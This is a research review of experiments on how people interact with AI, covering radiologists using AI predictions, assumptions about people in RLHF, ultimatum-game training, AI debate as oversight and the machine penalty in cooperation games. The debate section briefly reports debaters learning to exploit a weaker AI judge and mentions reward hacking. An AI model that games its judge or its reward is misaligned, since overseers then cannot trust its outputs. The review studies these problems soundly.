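*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) compared 227 professional radiologists with a rational benchmark. The study first circulated in July 2023, and the estimates that follow are from the August 2026 version.

The radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible condition, they estimated the probability that it was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's predicted probabilities, both or neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and had no access to the histories. Since most of these conditions have no definitive test, the researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the average judgement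 of five chest specialists.

The study used three designs. In one, 159 radiologists saw different patients in each condition. In another, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The last two designs show how the same radiologist's judgment of the same patient changes between conditions.

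The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions reduced the average gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18 percent, but did not improve their accuracy on average. Clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4 percent. The AI's predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent. They reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and when radiologists had been confident, without the AI, that a condition was absent.

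Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the radiologists were not updating correctly, since more information can't make a rational agent worse off on average. The harm from uncertain predictions is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because their main measure of error penalises some correct updates. It is the absolute difference between the reported probability and the diagnosis, scored as 0 or 1. If a radiologist would report 10 percent without the AI, and the correct probability given both the radiologist's information and the AI's prediction is 40 percent, moving to 40 percent raises the expected error from 0.42 to 0.48. Under squared error, which the experiment used to decide bonuses, the same move lowers it from 0.33 to 0.24.

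The harm to confident radiologists is better evidence. If their unaided probabilities were accurate, correct updating would have lowered their expected absolute error, averaged over the AI's possible predictions.

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model in which a radiologist combines two sources of evidence:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\,\log\frac{P(s_A\mid\text{present})}{P(s_A\mid\text{absent})}+d\,\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}.$$

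Here $p_0$ is the radiologist's probability without the AI, $p$ is the probability with it, and $s_A$ is the AI's prediction. A rational agent would set both weights, $b$ and $d$, to 1. It would also calculate the AI's term given what the radiologist had already seen, because both predictions are based on the same X-ray and the radiologist therefore already has part of the AI's evidence.

The best-fitting model had $b=0.26$ and $d=0.88$, and did not account for the overlap. Agarwal and colleagues call the low weight on the AI "automation neglect" and the failure to allow for overlap "signal dependence neglect". Suppose a radiologist working alone puts the probability of a condition at 20 percent, then sees an AI prediction that is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the two sources were independent, the correct answer would be 50 percent, so the fitted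 weights, which give about 30 percent, would produce too low an estimate. But if the AI has only picked up the same shadow the radiologist had already noticed, the correct answer is still 20 percent, and 30 is too high.

Ignoring the overlap can even move people in the wrong direction. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this happened in 22.5 percent of cases. In these cases, the AI's predictions increased the radiologists' average error by 0.042 but reduced a simulated rational agent's error by 0.085.

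Automation neglect is less well established than the failure to account for overlap. In a further analysis, Agarwal and colleagues corrected the radiologists' unaided probabilities for miscalibration, the tendency to report probabilities that are systematically too high or too low. The model in which radiologists ignore overlap still fitted best, but the weights became 0.60 and 0.64, so the radiologists seem to give the AI almost the same relative weight as their own reading. The evidence for automation neglect therefore depends heavily on how the researchers treat the reported probabilities. They had preregistered the experiment, but not this part of the analysis.

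Agarwal and colleagues calculate that if radiologists can't learn to avoid these mistakes, it is usually best to leave a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. If radiologists were rational, it would be best to show them the prediction in many more cases.

Whether the mistakes count as bias under the standard of Hullman and colleagues depends on what the radiologists knew. They read about the AI's accuracy for each condition, saw its predictions for 50 example X-rays, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly, including one on what a predicted probability of 80 percent means. They also learned that the AI used only the X-ray. A careful radiologist could infer that the AI's evidence overlapped with their own, but not by how much, and the correct weight to give its prediction depends on the amount of overlap. Agarwal and colleagues leave open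 whether the radiologists updated badly or updated well from a wrong idea of the AI. An experiment could distinguish these explanations by showing some radiologists how often the AI had been right in past cases where it disagreed with them.

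## Assumptions about people in methods for training and overseeing AI

The radiologists used an AI's output to make their judgements, but developers also use people's judgements to train AI. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, and a program uses their choices to infer a reward function, which gives each output or action a score. The developers then train the AI to score highly. The inference depends on a theory of how people choose, and if that theory is wrong, the AI may learn to pursue something that nobody wanted.

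### Choices as noisy evidence of a preference

The usual theory is that a person has a fixed reward function $R$ and mostly, but not always, picks the option with the higher reward. The Boltzmann choice formula gives the probability of choosing option $A$ over option $B$:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{e^{\beta R_A}}{e^{\beta R_A}+e^{\beta R_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_A-R_B)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. Suppose $A$ is worth 2 and $B$ is worth 1. The person picks $A$ 50 percent of the time when $\beta=0$, 73 percent when $\beta=1$, and 95 percent when $\beta=3$.

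RLHF uses the formula to estimate people's values from their choices. If people pick $A$ 73 percent of the time, the program, with $\beta$ set to 1, estimates that $A$ is worth 1 more than $B$. A difference of 2 with $\beta=0.5$ would fit equally well, but this ambiguity of scale is as harmless as it was for the wrist robot's weights. Systematic error is more of a problem. If people regularly pick the longer of two answers because it looks more careful, the formula cannot represent this as a mistake, so the program's estimates treat length as something they value.

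### Reward received or regret

When people compare stretches of behaviour instead of single answers, the theory also has to specify what they are scoring. Most methods assume that it is the partial return, the sum of the rewards collected during the stretch. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best available decisions. If chance plays no part in what happens, then

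$$\text{regret}=V(\text{start})-\big[\text{partial return}+V(\text{end})\big],$$

where $V$ is the best total that is still attainable from a given position.

For example, suppose a delivery van loses 1 point per move and starts five moves from its destination. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. It loses 2 points in each clip, so a theory based on partial return predicts an even split. But the van is three moves from its destination after the first clip and seven after the second. The regret is 0 for the first and $-5-(-2-7)=4$ for the second, so with $\beta=1$ the regret theory predicts that people will choose the first clip 98 percent of the time.

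Knox and colleagues tested the two theories with a game of this kind. The researchers set the goal, and participants from Mechanical Turk first learned the rewards by driving the van themselves. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers removed people who did poorly on a comprehension test or who preferred driving into a sheep to avoiding it, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

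They scored each theory by its average log loss, which is lower when the theory gives a higher probability to what people actually chose. Guessing scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 50, 54 and 57 percent for people's choices. Regret predicts better than partial return, but neither predicts individual choices well. Some participants answered "same", and no theory can score below 0.69 on those answers. More direct evidence against partial return is that, among pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more.

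The choice of theory also affected what a machine learned from the data. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret theory more often produced a van that drove almost perfectly. With 181 or more, both theories always produced such a van. This comparison gave partial return an advantage, because Knox and colleagues had collected a second batch of preferences solely to improve its results. Without that batch, partial return produced vans that did worse than moving at random.

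The poor performance comes from a failure of identification, meaning that the same choices can fit scoring rules that call for different behaviour. Suppose that each move earned 1 point instead of losing 1. The totals for both two-move clips would rise by the same amount, so the partial-return theory would predict the same choices, but the best behaviour would now be to drive around forever. Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret would rule out such reversals. Their proof assumes that people can recognise the best decisions, which is least likely in the tasks where developers most need help.

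### Changing people to fit the theory

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people's choices fit the theory instead of looking for a theory that fit better. They used the delivery game again and compared three interventions with control groups. One displayed each clip's partial return or regret without telling participants to use it. Another taught participants to calculate one of these scores and choose by it. The mildest changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" in the control group to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

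| Intervention | Target theory | People (treated / control) | Did choices move closer to the theory? | Did the machine learn better rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on screen | Partial return | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Score on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
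| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No | Yes |
| New question | Partial return | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The results in the last two columns don't always match. People trained to use partial return did so, but the machine learned worse rewards from them, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute to the identification problem. In a new game, the choices of people trained to use regret fitted the regret theory no better than the control group's, yet the machine learned better rewards from them. Conformity to the theory therefore can't fully explain why learning improved. The results of the smaller experiments are less certain than their P values suggest, because the tests compare individual judgements, around 50 per person, and a few unusual people in a group of ten could have a large influence.

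Whether such interventions repair the method depends on what they leave unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues intend to change only how people turn their goals into answers, which is plausible in the game because everyone had learned the same point values. If a program will interpret the answers as judgments of decision quality, it makes sense to ask about decision quality. The researchers also suggest collecting judgments of both outcomes and decisions. A machine could learn both that winning a lottery is better than losing and that buying the ticket was a mistake.

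Outside the game, annotators have no table of points. Someone judging an AI's advice on a family dispute can't calculate regret from a reward function they have never written down. Training may then teach them what to value as well as how to report it, and researchers couldn't detect this without a known reward function. The interventions also can't show that the original theory describes people, because choices that fit partial return only after participants have learned to calculate it are evidence about the training. As a possible check, researchers could show people the finished AIs trained on answers to differently worded questions and ask which they would rather use.

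A further experiment shows how hard it is to steer people's answers through question wording. It added tunnels that moved the van to a random place, so good decisions could have bad outcomes. A question intended to make people weigh the van's final position instead shifted their choices significantly towards regret.

These findings matter most for AI agents that act over many steps. Most RLHF for language models compares single responses, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the theories largely coincide in that case.

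### When people know that a machine is learning from them

RLHF and recommender systems usually also rely on the assumption that people choose as they would if no machine were learning from their choices. Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers to split a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often turn down low ones.

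*Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) reports two experiments. In the first, 213 people each accepted or rejected 24 offers of 1 to 6 dollars out of 10. About half read that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected more offers of 3 dollars or less than the control group did ($P=0.01$), but the groups did not detectably differ on higher offers. Self-interest could explain this, since a fairer AI would offer them more later. The second experiment therefore added a group who read that only other people would face the AI. This group also rejected more low offers than the control group, and its rejection rate did not differ significantly from that of people training an AI they would face themselves ($P=0.69$).

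Participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer. The software picked one round at random and paid 5 percent of its value, so rejecting 3 dollars cost 15 cents if that round was picked, or about 0.6 cents on average. A bigger worry is that the training groups saw a picture of a webcam on every round as a reminder, and the control group didn't. Feeling watched could make people stand up for fairness even if they gave no thought to the AI. A control group that saw the webcam picture but was told nothing about training would separate the two explanations.

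Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024) extended the work to five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU Arts & Sciences, part of the researchers' university. People again changed their behaviour whether or not they could benefit, and the change persisted when they played again without training an AI. In WashU Arts & Sciences' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, Kool was cautious about the motive and said that participants "may not really be thinking about the future consequences".

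In later experiments, reported in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025), some participants learned that they were training an AI to respond to proposals they would make themselves in a later session. A selfish participant should accept low offers, both to collect the money now and to teach the AI to accept low offers later. Participants still rejected unfair offers. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign of intuition rather than deliberation. The rejections are stronger evidence against selfish calculation than against deliberation, because someone who had thought carefully and wanted the AI to reject unfair offers would also have rejected them.

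Such data would mislead a developer who wants to predict how people ordinarily play the ultimatum game. But the rejections may still be a fair record of what participants wanted the machine to learn, so a developer who wants to know how people think an AI *should* play might prefer this data.

People who use recommenders have a more obvious reason to act strategically. In the music experiment, Cen and colleagues found that listeners who expected recommendations differed in more than the number of ratings they gave. They also skipped three more songs within the first five seconds, clicked other controls about seven more times and spent less time on each song. They seem to have been sampling songs quickly to give the algorithm more information, giving up some enjoyment in the moment. A service that treated every quick skip as dislike would misinterpret this behavior. The instructions didn't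 mention the other controls, so a wish to please the experimenters is again a poor explanation.

People with more to gain from recommendations seem to have responded more to the prospect of getting them. That prospect added 4.7 ratings among people who used music recommenders more than once a week and 1.5 among the rest. Cen and colleagues had planned to compare TikTok users with others but mistakenly left that question out of the survey. They used this comparison instead, so it deserves less weight than the main results.

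### Debate and the judge who knows less

Comparing outputs works only if people can tell which is better. For questions beyond the judge's expertise, Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker AI picks the winner. The game is zero-sum, so whatever one debater gains, the other loses. If the winner scores 1, the loser scores −1, and the judge picks the true side with probability $p$, then the honest debater's expected score is

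$$p-(1-p)=2p-1.$$

If the honest side wins with probability $p$ above one half, a debater that can choose its side does better by defending the truth, so training it to win also trains it to be honest. With a win scored as 1 and a loss as −1, the honest side's expected score per debate is 0.8 at $p=0.9$ but only 0.1 at $p=0.55$. Below one half, the training rewards defending falsehoods. Debate therefore depends on judges favoring the truth more often than not when both sides argue as well as they can. Irving and colleagues expect this because lying convincingly should be harder than refuting a lie.

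In 2022, Parrish and colleagues tested debates of one and two turns, with human debaters and judges and questions about reading passages. Neither version significantly improved judges' accuracy, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. Khan and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with AIs, kept the hidden text and used both human and AI judges. Debate again improved judges' accuracy, and judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

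Judging a debate about a hidden text is probably easier than judging the disputes debate is meant for. An honest debater can supply what the judge is missing by quoting the right sentence from the text, but no quotation can give a layperson the years of study needed to judge a dispute about biology. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate without a hidden text did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly, but its judges were AIs. The hidden text may also not be the only reason for the better results, since the later human debaters were stronger.

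### Human judges without a hidden text

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments, with 507 participants in total, that tested human judges without a hidden text. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model from Anthropic, and each made three arguments of up to 100 words. Like Rahman and colleagues (2025), the researchers recorded what judges believed beforehand. About half of the judges started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

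In the main experiment, judges chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent ($P=0.028$, corrected for multiple tests). Consultancy did not improve accuracy, which was 51 percent before and 49 percent after.

The result is weaker than it appears. Of the 92 people in the group, 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. The 95 percent interval for accuracy after the debate is about 47 to 68 percent, which includes chance. The group's low starting accuracy also looks like bad luck, since the other four groups started at 50 to 52 percent. If many of the answers were guesses, asking again would have moved accuracy back towards 50 percent even without the debate.

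Two other groups also answered again after reading a debate, before discussing it with other judges. Accuracy rose from 52 to 63 percent in one group and from 50 to 54 percent in the other, but neither rise was significant alone. Across all three groups, which total 324 people, accuracy rose from 48 to 59 percent, with an interval of about 53 to 64 percent for the later figure. The combined result is better evidence that debate helps, though the advantage for the truth is small. With $p=0.59$, the honest debater's expected score is 0.18.

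Carro and colleagues also asked 89 people to read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. Accuracy was 58.4 percent, almost the same as in the main experiment but not significantly above chance. The interval for the difference between the two experiments runs from −15 to +13 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the benefit carries over, but the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

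Judges' confidence was more informative. In a combined sample, 61 percent of all judgements were correct after the debate. Judges reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100 in 28 percent of the sample, and 75 percent of those judgements were correct. A developer could train only on the confident judgements, but this would mean discarding most of the data.

### Opponents and practice

In every debate the judge hears one honest speaker, while the consultant defended the false statement in half of the sessions. A judge who always believed this consultant would be right half the time. A real AI adviser that is right 80 percent of the time would give a trusting judge 80 percent accuracy, which is more than any of these debates achieved. The finding that debate beats consultancy therefore doesn't show that it beats ordinary advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025), which reports two studies of human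 judges, emphasises how hard it is to help people who can already see the output of a mostly correct AI.

The results may also depend on how well the dishonest debater lies. Carro and colleagues instructed each debater to argue consistently for its side, because developers train models such as Claude to be truthful and the two debaters might otherwise drift towards the same position. A model that lies only on instruction may lie less well than one that has learned to win by lying. If so, the experiment overstates the advantage of truth. Repeating the test with people after training both debaters to win would show whether the advantage remains.

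The judges had no training, and each read a single debate. This prevents earlier debates from influencing a judgement, but it tests only novices. People who judged hundreds of debates and learned the right answers afterwards might learn to recognise evasions, but they might also develop habits that a debater could learn to exploit. Instructions on how to weigh arguments would raise the same problem as the delivery game, because better scores on practice questions would not show that judges had become better at recognising the truth when nobody can check the answer.

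Replacing people with AI judges is cheaper, but the results from human judges don't carry over to AI judges. In the same study, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 percent but lowered that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85 to 79 percent, though the drop was not quite statistically significant. Much of the newest work still uses AI judges because training requires so many verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), for example, studies debate as a way to produce the reward signal. Carro and colleagues cite two other results from 2026. In one, training by debate reduced reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. In the other, debaters trained with a weaker AI judge's verdicts became better at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge.

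## The machine partner: what participants believe about it

Treiman and colleagues found that people played the ultimatum game differently when told that an AI would learn from their answers, even though people who weren't told this saw the same range of offers. When the other player is itself a machine, the treatment includes both how the machine behaves and what participants think it is. Two studies can run the same program and get different results because they describe it differently. A study that changes the behaviour and the description together can't show which of them mattered.

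### What 90 studies with computer players found

March's review of 90 experiments with computer players included only strategic games grounded in economic theory, which left out most research on chatbots and avatars. March also excluded studies that deceived participants or did not refer openly to computer players. The findings therefore mostly describe people who knew they were playing a program.

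March concludes that people often behave differently when computers replace human opponents, and that they generally play more selfishly and more rationally, that is, closer to the equilibrium prediction. March also finds that people often learn to exploit computer players, even ones that respond to their choices and about which they know little. They cannot exploit every algorithm, however. In one market experiment, people outperformed many simple learning algorithms but could not beat one that only imitated.

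Participants may play more rationally against computers for reasons that have little to do with their attitudes to machines. In about half of the studies, the computer played an equilibrium strategy, and in most of those, participants received a full explanation of it. Knowing what an opponent will do makes it easier to work out the best response. Participants may also copy the strategy they have just read about, as March warns, because they think it is the right way to play.

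Some studies avoid this by having the computer repeat choices that people made in an earlier session. Participants' behaviour usually still moves closer to equilibrium, according to March, though in one matching market people behaved the same against 39 such programs as against 39 people. Only 54 of the 90 studies compared play with and without computer players.

March describes an asset-market study in which Farjam and Kirchkamp varied only what traders believed about each other. Every trader was human, and in some markets the traders knew this. In the others, they knew only that computers might be trading, and price bubbles were smaller.

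### Who gets the machine's money

An experimenter who asks people to share money with a machine has to decide what happens to the machine's earnings and whether to tell participants. Von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, checked the instructions of 160 earlier studies and found that 132 did not include this information. In 14, the machine "earned" the money, and in five nobody did. Seven studies paid it to an uninvolved person and two to the program's creator.

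To find out whether this matters, they recruited 1,198 people in the United States, of whom 899 made decisions, and assigned them to six treatments. Each decision-maker chose 30 times between two ways of dividing money, one of which was better for the decision-maker. Some played a dictator game, in which the partner had no say. Others played a game in which the partner first decided whether to leave the choice to the decision-maker. The table combines both games.

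| Partner | Who receives the partner's earnings | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person | That person | 29.9% |
| Machine | Another participant | 24.3% |
| Machine | The programmer | 23.5% |
| Machine | Participants read nothing about it | 14.5% |
| Machine | The machine | 13.4% |
| Machine | Nobody | 9.4% |

Generosity falls by about 21 percentage points between the first row and the last, but about 15 of those points return when another participant receives the machine's earnings. Most of the apparent selfishness towards machines in this experiment therefore occurs because no person would benefit. Keeping the money also makes sense for participants who want to maximize the experiment's total payout, because money given to a machine without a human beneficiary is never paid out. A smaller drop remains even when a person benefits, so having a machine between giver and receiver seems to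 matter too.

People who read nothing about the earnings behaved like those who read that the machine kept them. When asked after the game, 42 percent of the people who had read nothing thought that nobody received the money. Von Schenk and colleagues then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play, and only 18 percent thought so. The researchers conclude that players believed what made it easier to keep the money. This is plausible, but the two groups were recruited separately and a different research assistant classified each group's answers, and these differences could account for part of the gap. A better test would ask a random half of the players before the game and the other half after it.

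If participants aren't told about the machine's earnings, a study therefore can't separate how they feel about machines from what they guess about the money. March makes a similar point about public-goods games, citing Yamakawa and Okano's finding that people contribute more when other participants receive the computer players' earnings. In ordinary life, a company usually collects what its machine earns. The version with a programmer comes closest to this, but only two of the 160 studies used it.

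### Naming the partner as a machine

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people were less inclined to cooperate with an AI than with a person, a difference researchers call the machine penalty. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) tests for this penalty while keeping the beneficiary the same. ChatGPT made decisions on behalf of a real participant, who received the resulting payoff as if they had decided themselves.

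The main experiment had 2,905 participants and five games. In most treatments, participants whose partner had AI support made two decisions, one in case the partner decided and one in case ChatGPT did. When the partner decided, participants cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 56 percent of the time and trusted the partner 74 percent of the time. When ChatGPT decided, these rates were 49 and 62 percent. A person received the money either way, so the lack of a human beneficiary can't explain these differences.

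In another treatment, participants could not tell whether a person or ChatGPT had decided, and the penalty disappeared. Dvorak and colleagues summarise behaviour with an index of how far people's choices raise payoffs. When participants knew whether the partner had delegated, the index was 0.71 towards people and 0.63 towards ChatGPT. When delegation was hidden, partners delegated 41 percent of the decisions. If participants had expected this rate and averaged their responses to people and ChatGPT accordingly, the index would have been about 0.68. It was 0.71, even though participants said they expected others to delegate.

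Perhaps people treat a partner as human until told otherwise. But asking for two answers side by side may also suggest to participants that the answers should differ. A group that made only one decision, knowing that ChatGPT made their partner's choices, would help to separate these explanations.

Participants in this experiment decided before seeing what ChatGPT would do, so they were responding to their idea of it. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) varied the machine's behaviour as well as the label. They recruited 1,152 students in China, so the results may not hold in countries where people cooperate with AI more or less readily. Each student played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each time, and exchanged messages before each choice. The partners were other students or one of three versions of GPT-4,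 instructed to be selfish, cooperative or fair. The fair version was told to balance its own interest against the common one, giving slightly more weight to its own.

Half of the students knew whether their partners were "humans" or "intelligent machines". These students cooperated significantly less with selfish and cooperative agents than with other students. They also cooperated less with fair agents, by an estimated 0.11 standard deviations, but this difference was not significant ($P=0.3$). With 144 students per group, the 95 percent interval runs from about a third of a standard deviation less cooperation to slightly more, so the data do not rule out that students cooperated less with fair agents too. Students also broke their promises more often with fair agents than with each other. The overall cooperation rate does not show this because students reached more agreements with fair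 agents.

The other half read only that they were playing with "intelligent machines or humans", and Wang and colleagues report the same main results for this group. So the difference between the agents does not depend on an explicit label, although some students may have recognised a machine from its messages. Across the three kinds of agent, students cooperated most with those that occasionally broke promises. But the agents also differed in other ways, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only a correlation.

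People can easily exploit a partner that always cooperates if they will never meet it again. Anwar and Georgalos (2026, *Playing Against the Machine*) used a repeated version of the game, in which each round had an 80 percent chance of being followed by another with the same partner. Their 234 participants knew whether they faced GPT-5.2 or another participant. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. A single chat at the start raised this to 84 percent, and a chat before every round raised it to 85 percent. With a chat before every round, people cooperated about 8 percentage points less with another person than with the AI.

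The label may not explain this last difference, since much else changed along with it. GPT-5.2 almost always opened by cooperating and rarely defected first. People had 120 seconds to chat with it, to allow for delays in its replies, but only 40 seconds with each other. The AI sessions with chat took place in Lancaster, while the sessions with human partners and the AI sessions without chat took place in Birmingham, so the measured effects of the partner and of chat could both partly reflect differences between the laboratories. Anwar and Georgalos expect the location not to matter, because both laboratories recruit similar students and used the same software. But they had no group of human pairs without chat, so the experiment can't show that chat removed a machine penalty, since there may not have been one without chat.

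They also estimated that, among people who chatted before every round, the most common strategy against a person was tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and against the AI it was unconditional cooperation. As they note, the data can't cleanly separate the two strategies, because someone playing tit-for-tat against a partner that never defects also cooperates in every round.

### What people expect of a language model

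An experimenter can study expectations more directly by asking people to choose before they learn anything about the machine's play. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) does this with a guessing game. Three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100. Whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins 3 pounds, and tied players split the prize.

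The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed about 67, and there is no point in choosing a higher number. If all the players see this, the target can't exceed about 44, and so on down to 0, which is the Nash equilibrium. How far down a player should go depends on how far the others will go.

The 72 students in the experiment chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude ($P=0.004$). Three chose 0 against students, and 11 did so against the models. Of these 11, six said the models could reason their way to 0. Four expected the models to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

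Barak and Costa-Gomes had already put the question to the models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, and both had chosen 50. Against two such opponents, a student who chooses $x$ faces a target of

$$\frac23\cdot\frac{x+50+50}{3}=\frac{2(x+100)}{9}.$$

The target is 22.2 when $x=0$ and 33.1 when $x=49$, and in both cases it is closer to $x$ than to 50. Every guess below 50 wins the whole prize. The students who expected flawless reasoning were wrong about these two models, but they earned as much as anyone who had foreseen the guesses of 50. So the experiment shows that students expected something different from the models, but we can't tell from their winnings whose expectations were right.

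It is hard to infer from the students' guesses what they expected the models to choose. If two opponents choose the same number, any lower number beats them, so a guess of 23 wins whether they both choose 30 or both choose 90. Paying students to predict the models' guesses would measure the students' beliefs better.

The instructions may also have shaped those beliefs. They described the opponents as "advanced language models", which encourages people to expect sophisticated play. Students still read the original sentence about two anonymous participants and were then asked to "suppose" that these were models. They were not told what would happen to a model's share of the prize, which is relevant to the four students who expected to split it.

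Finally, every student played against people before playing against the models, and people often choose lower numbers after thinking about the game for longer. In three of the four sessions, students had already played several versions of the game before the human contest used in the comparison. In the other session, that contest came first. Without that session, the gap shrinks from 6 points to 4.1 and is no longer significant ($P=0.15$). Barak and Costa-Gomes put more weight on the choices of 0, which still rose from 5.6 to 16.7 percent in the remaining three sessions, though the rise is not significant at the usual threshold either ($P=0.066$).

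### When there is no AI

Some experiments on human-AI interaction don't use an AI. Of the 22 reliance experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven simulated the AI and 15 used a real one. In the Wizard of Oz method, a hidden person or script plays the machine's part. For example, in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), participants discussed moral dilemmas with what they thought was an autonomous AI. A confederate was playing recorded messages in a robotic voice, which let the researchers control what the "AI" said and when.

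*The AI behind the curtain* (Collins, 2026) explains why researchers find this attractive. A statistical model trained on public data is easy to build, but it usually predicts so much better than people that they should let it decide, which leaves little collaboration to study. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) wanted an adviser that made mistakes, so they wrote the advice themselves for a task about replacing ingredients in meals and made it correct 75 percent of the time.

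A participant who sees only a line of advice cannot tell whether a neural network or a researcher produced it. Substituting a researcher's advice for a machine's is harmless if participants believe the description and the advice resembles what a real system would give. Collins objects that researchers rarely test either assumption. The resemblance is particularly doubtful for mistakes, because researchers who invent errors must guess which ones a machine would make, and real systems can fail on cases that people find easy. Experiments with invented errors can show how people respond to advice that is wrong a quarter of the time, but not whether they would notice a real system's errors.

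Researchers who use a real AI may still misdescribe it to participants. Rastogi and colleagues (2022) studied anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first suggestion. They told participants that a model was 85 percent accurate and chose practice cases for which this was true. The model was only 66.5 percent accurate on the test cases, and the researchers reversed some of its predictions, so only 58.3 percent of the predictions participants saw in the main task were correct. Collins points out that these participants had been given good reason to trust the model. By the rational benchmark, following its advice was a sensible use of false information, so the experiment can't show how much of their reliance was bias.

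### The dispute over deception

Experimental economists would reject many of these designs for deceiving participants. In a passage Collins quotes, Andreas Ortmann describes deception by false statements as "factually banned in laboratory experimental economics", by a social norm rather than a law. Psychologists and interaction researchers have no such norm, though psychologists work under explicit ethical rules and debrief participants afterwards.

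The economists' case against deception is about control, because their experiments work only if participants believe the instructions about payoffs, partners and rules. Someone who suspects a lie may be playing a different game from the one the researcher is analysing. Collins cites Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people who suspected deception were less likely to go along with the group.

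Deception may also harm other researchers. Many participants on sites such as Mechanical Turk spend their days doing studies, and economists recruit from the same sites as interaction researchers. Debriefing makes deception ethically acceptable, but each time participants learn in a debriefing that the AI was fake, they have more reason to doubt the next one, even if it is real.

Some questions are about what people do when they don't know the truth about their partner. *Who are you?* (2026) tested whether an AI could impersonate a particular person more convincingly than a human impersonator could. Two participants believed they were playing together, but each was in a separate game with an AI. If they had known an AI might be present, they could have looked for signs of a machine instead of signs of the person. The researchers obtained separate ethical approval, had a facilitator watch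 every session, and asked participants about any suspicions before revealing the truth.

*AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) tested whether people would perform better at clicking on targets if they believed an AI was helping them, as a placebo can make a patient feel better. The AI support was fake, and the study needed deception because telling participants so would have removed the belief it was testing. The belief raised their expectations but not their performance.

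Deception can also separate the partner's label from its behaviour, because the same program can be presented as a human or a computer. In *A Computer-Based Method for the Investigation of Human Behavior* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021), students played 150 rounds of chicken, in which two cars drive at each other and each player decides whether to swerve. Some students thought they were playing the experimenter in the next room and others thought they were playing a computer, but all of them faced the same program. Those who thought their opponent was human took turns at swerving about twice as often as the others ($P=0.03$).

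But this is weak evidence that the label had an effect. The analysis covered only 18 students, and the printed statistics suggest that it treated each student's three phases of play as if they came from three different people. An experimenter is also an unusual opponent, because students may want to impress them.

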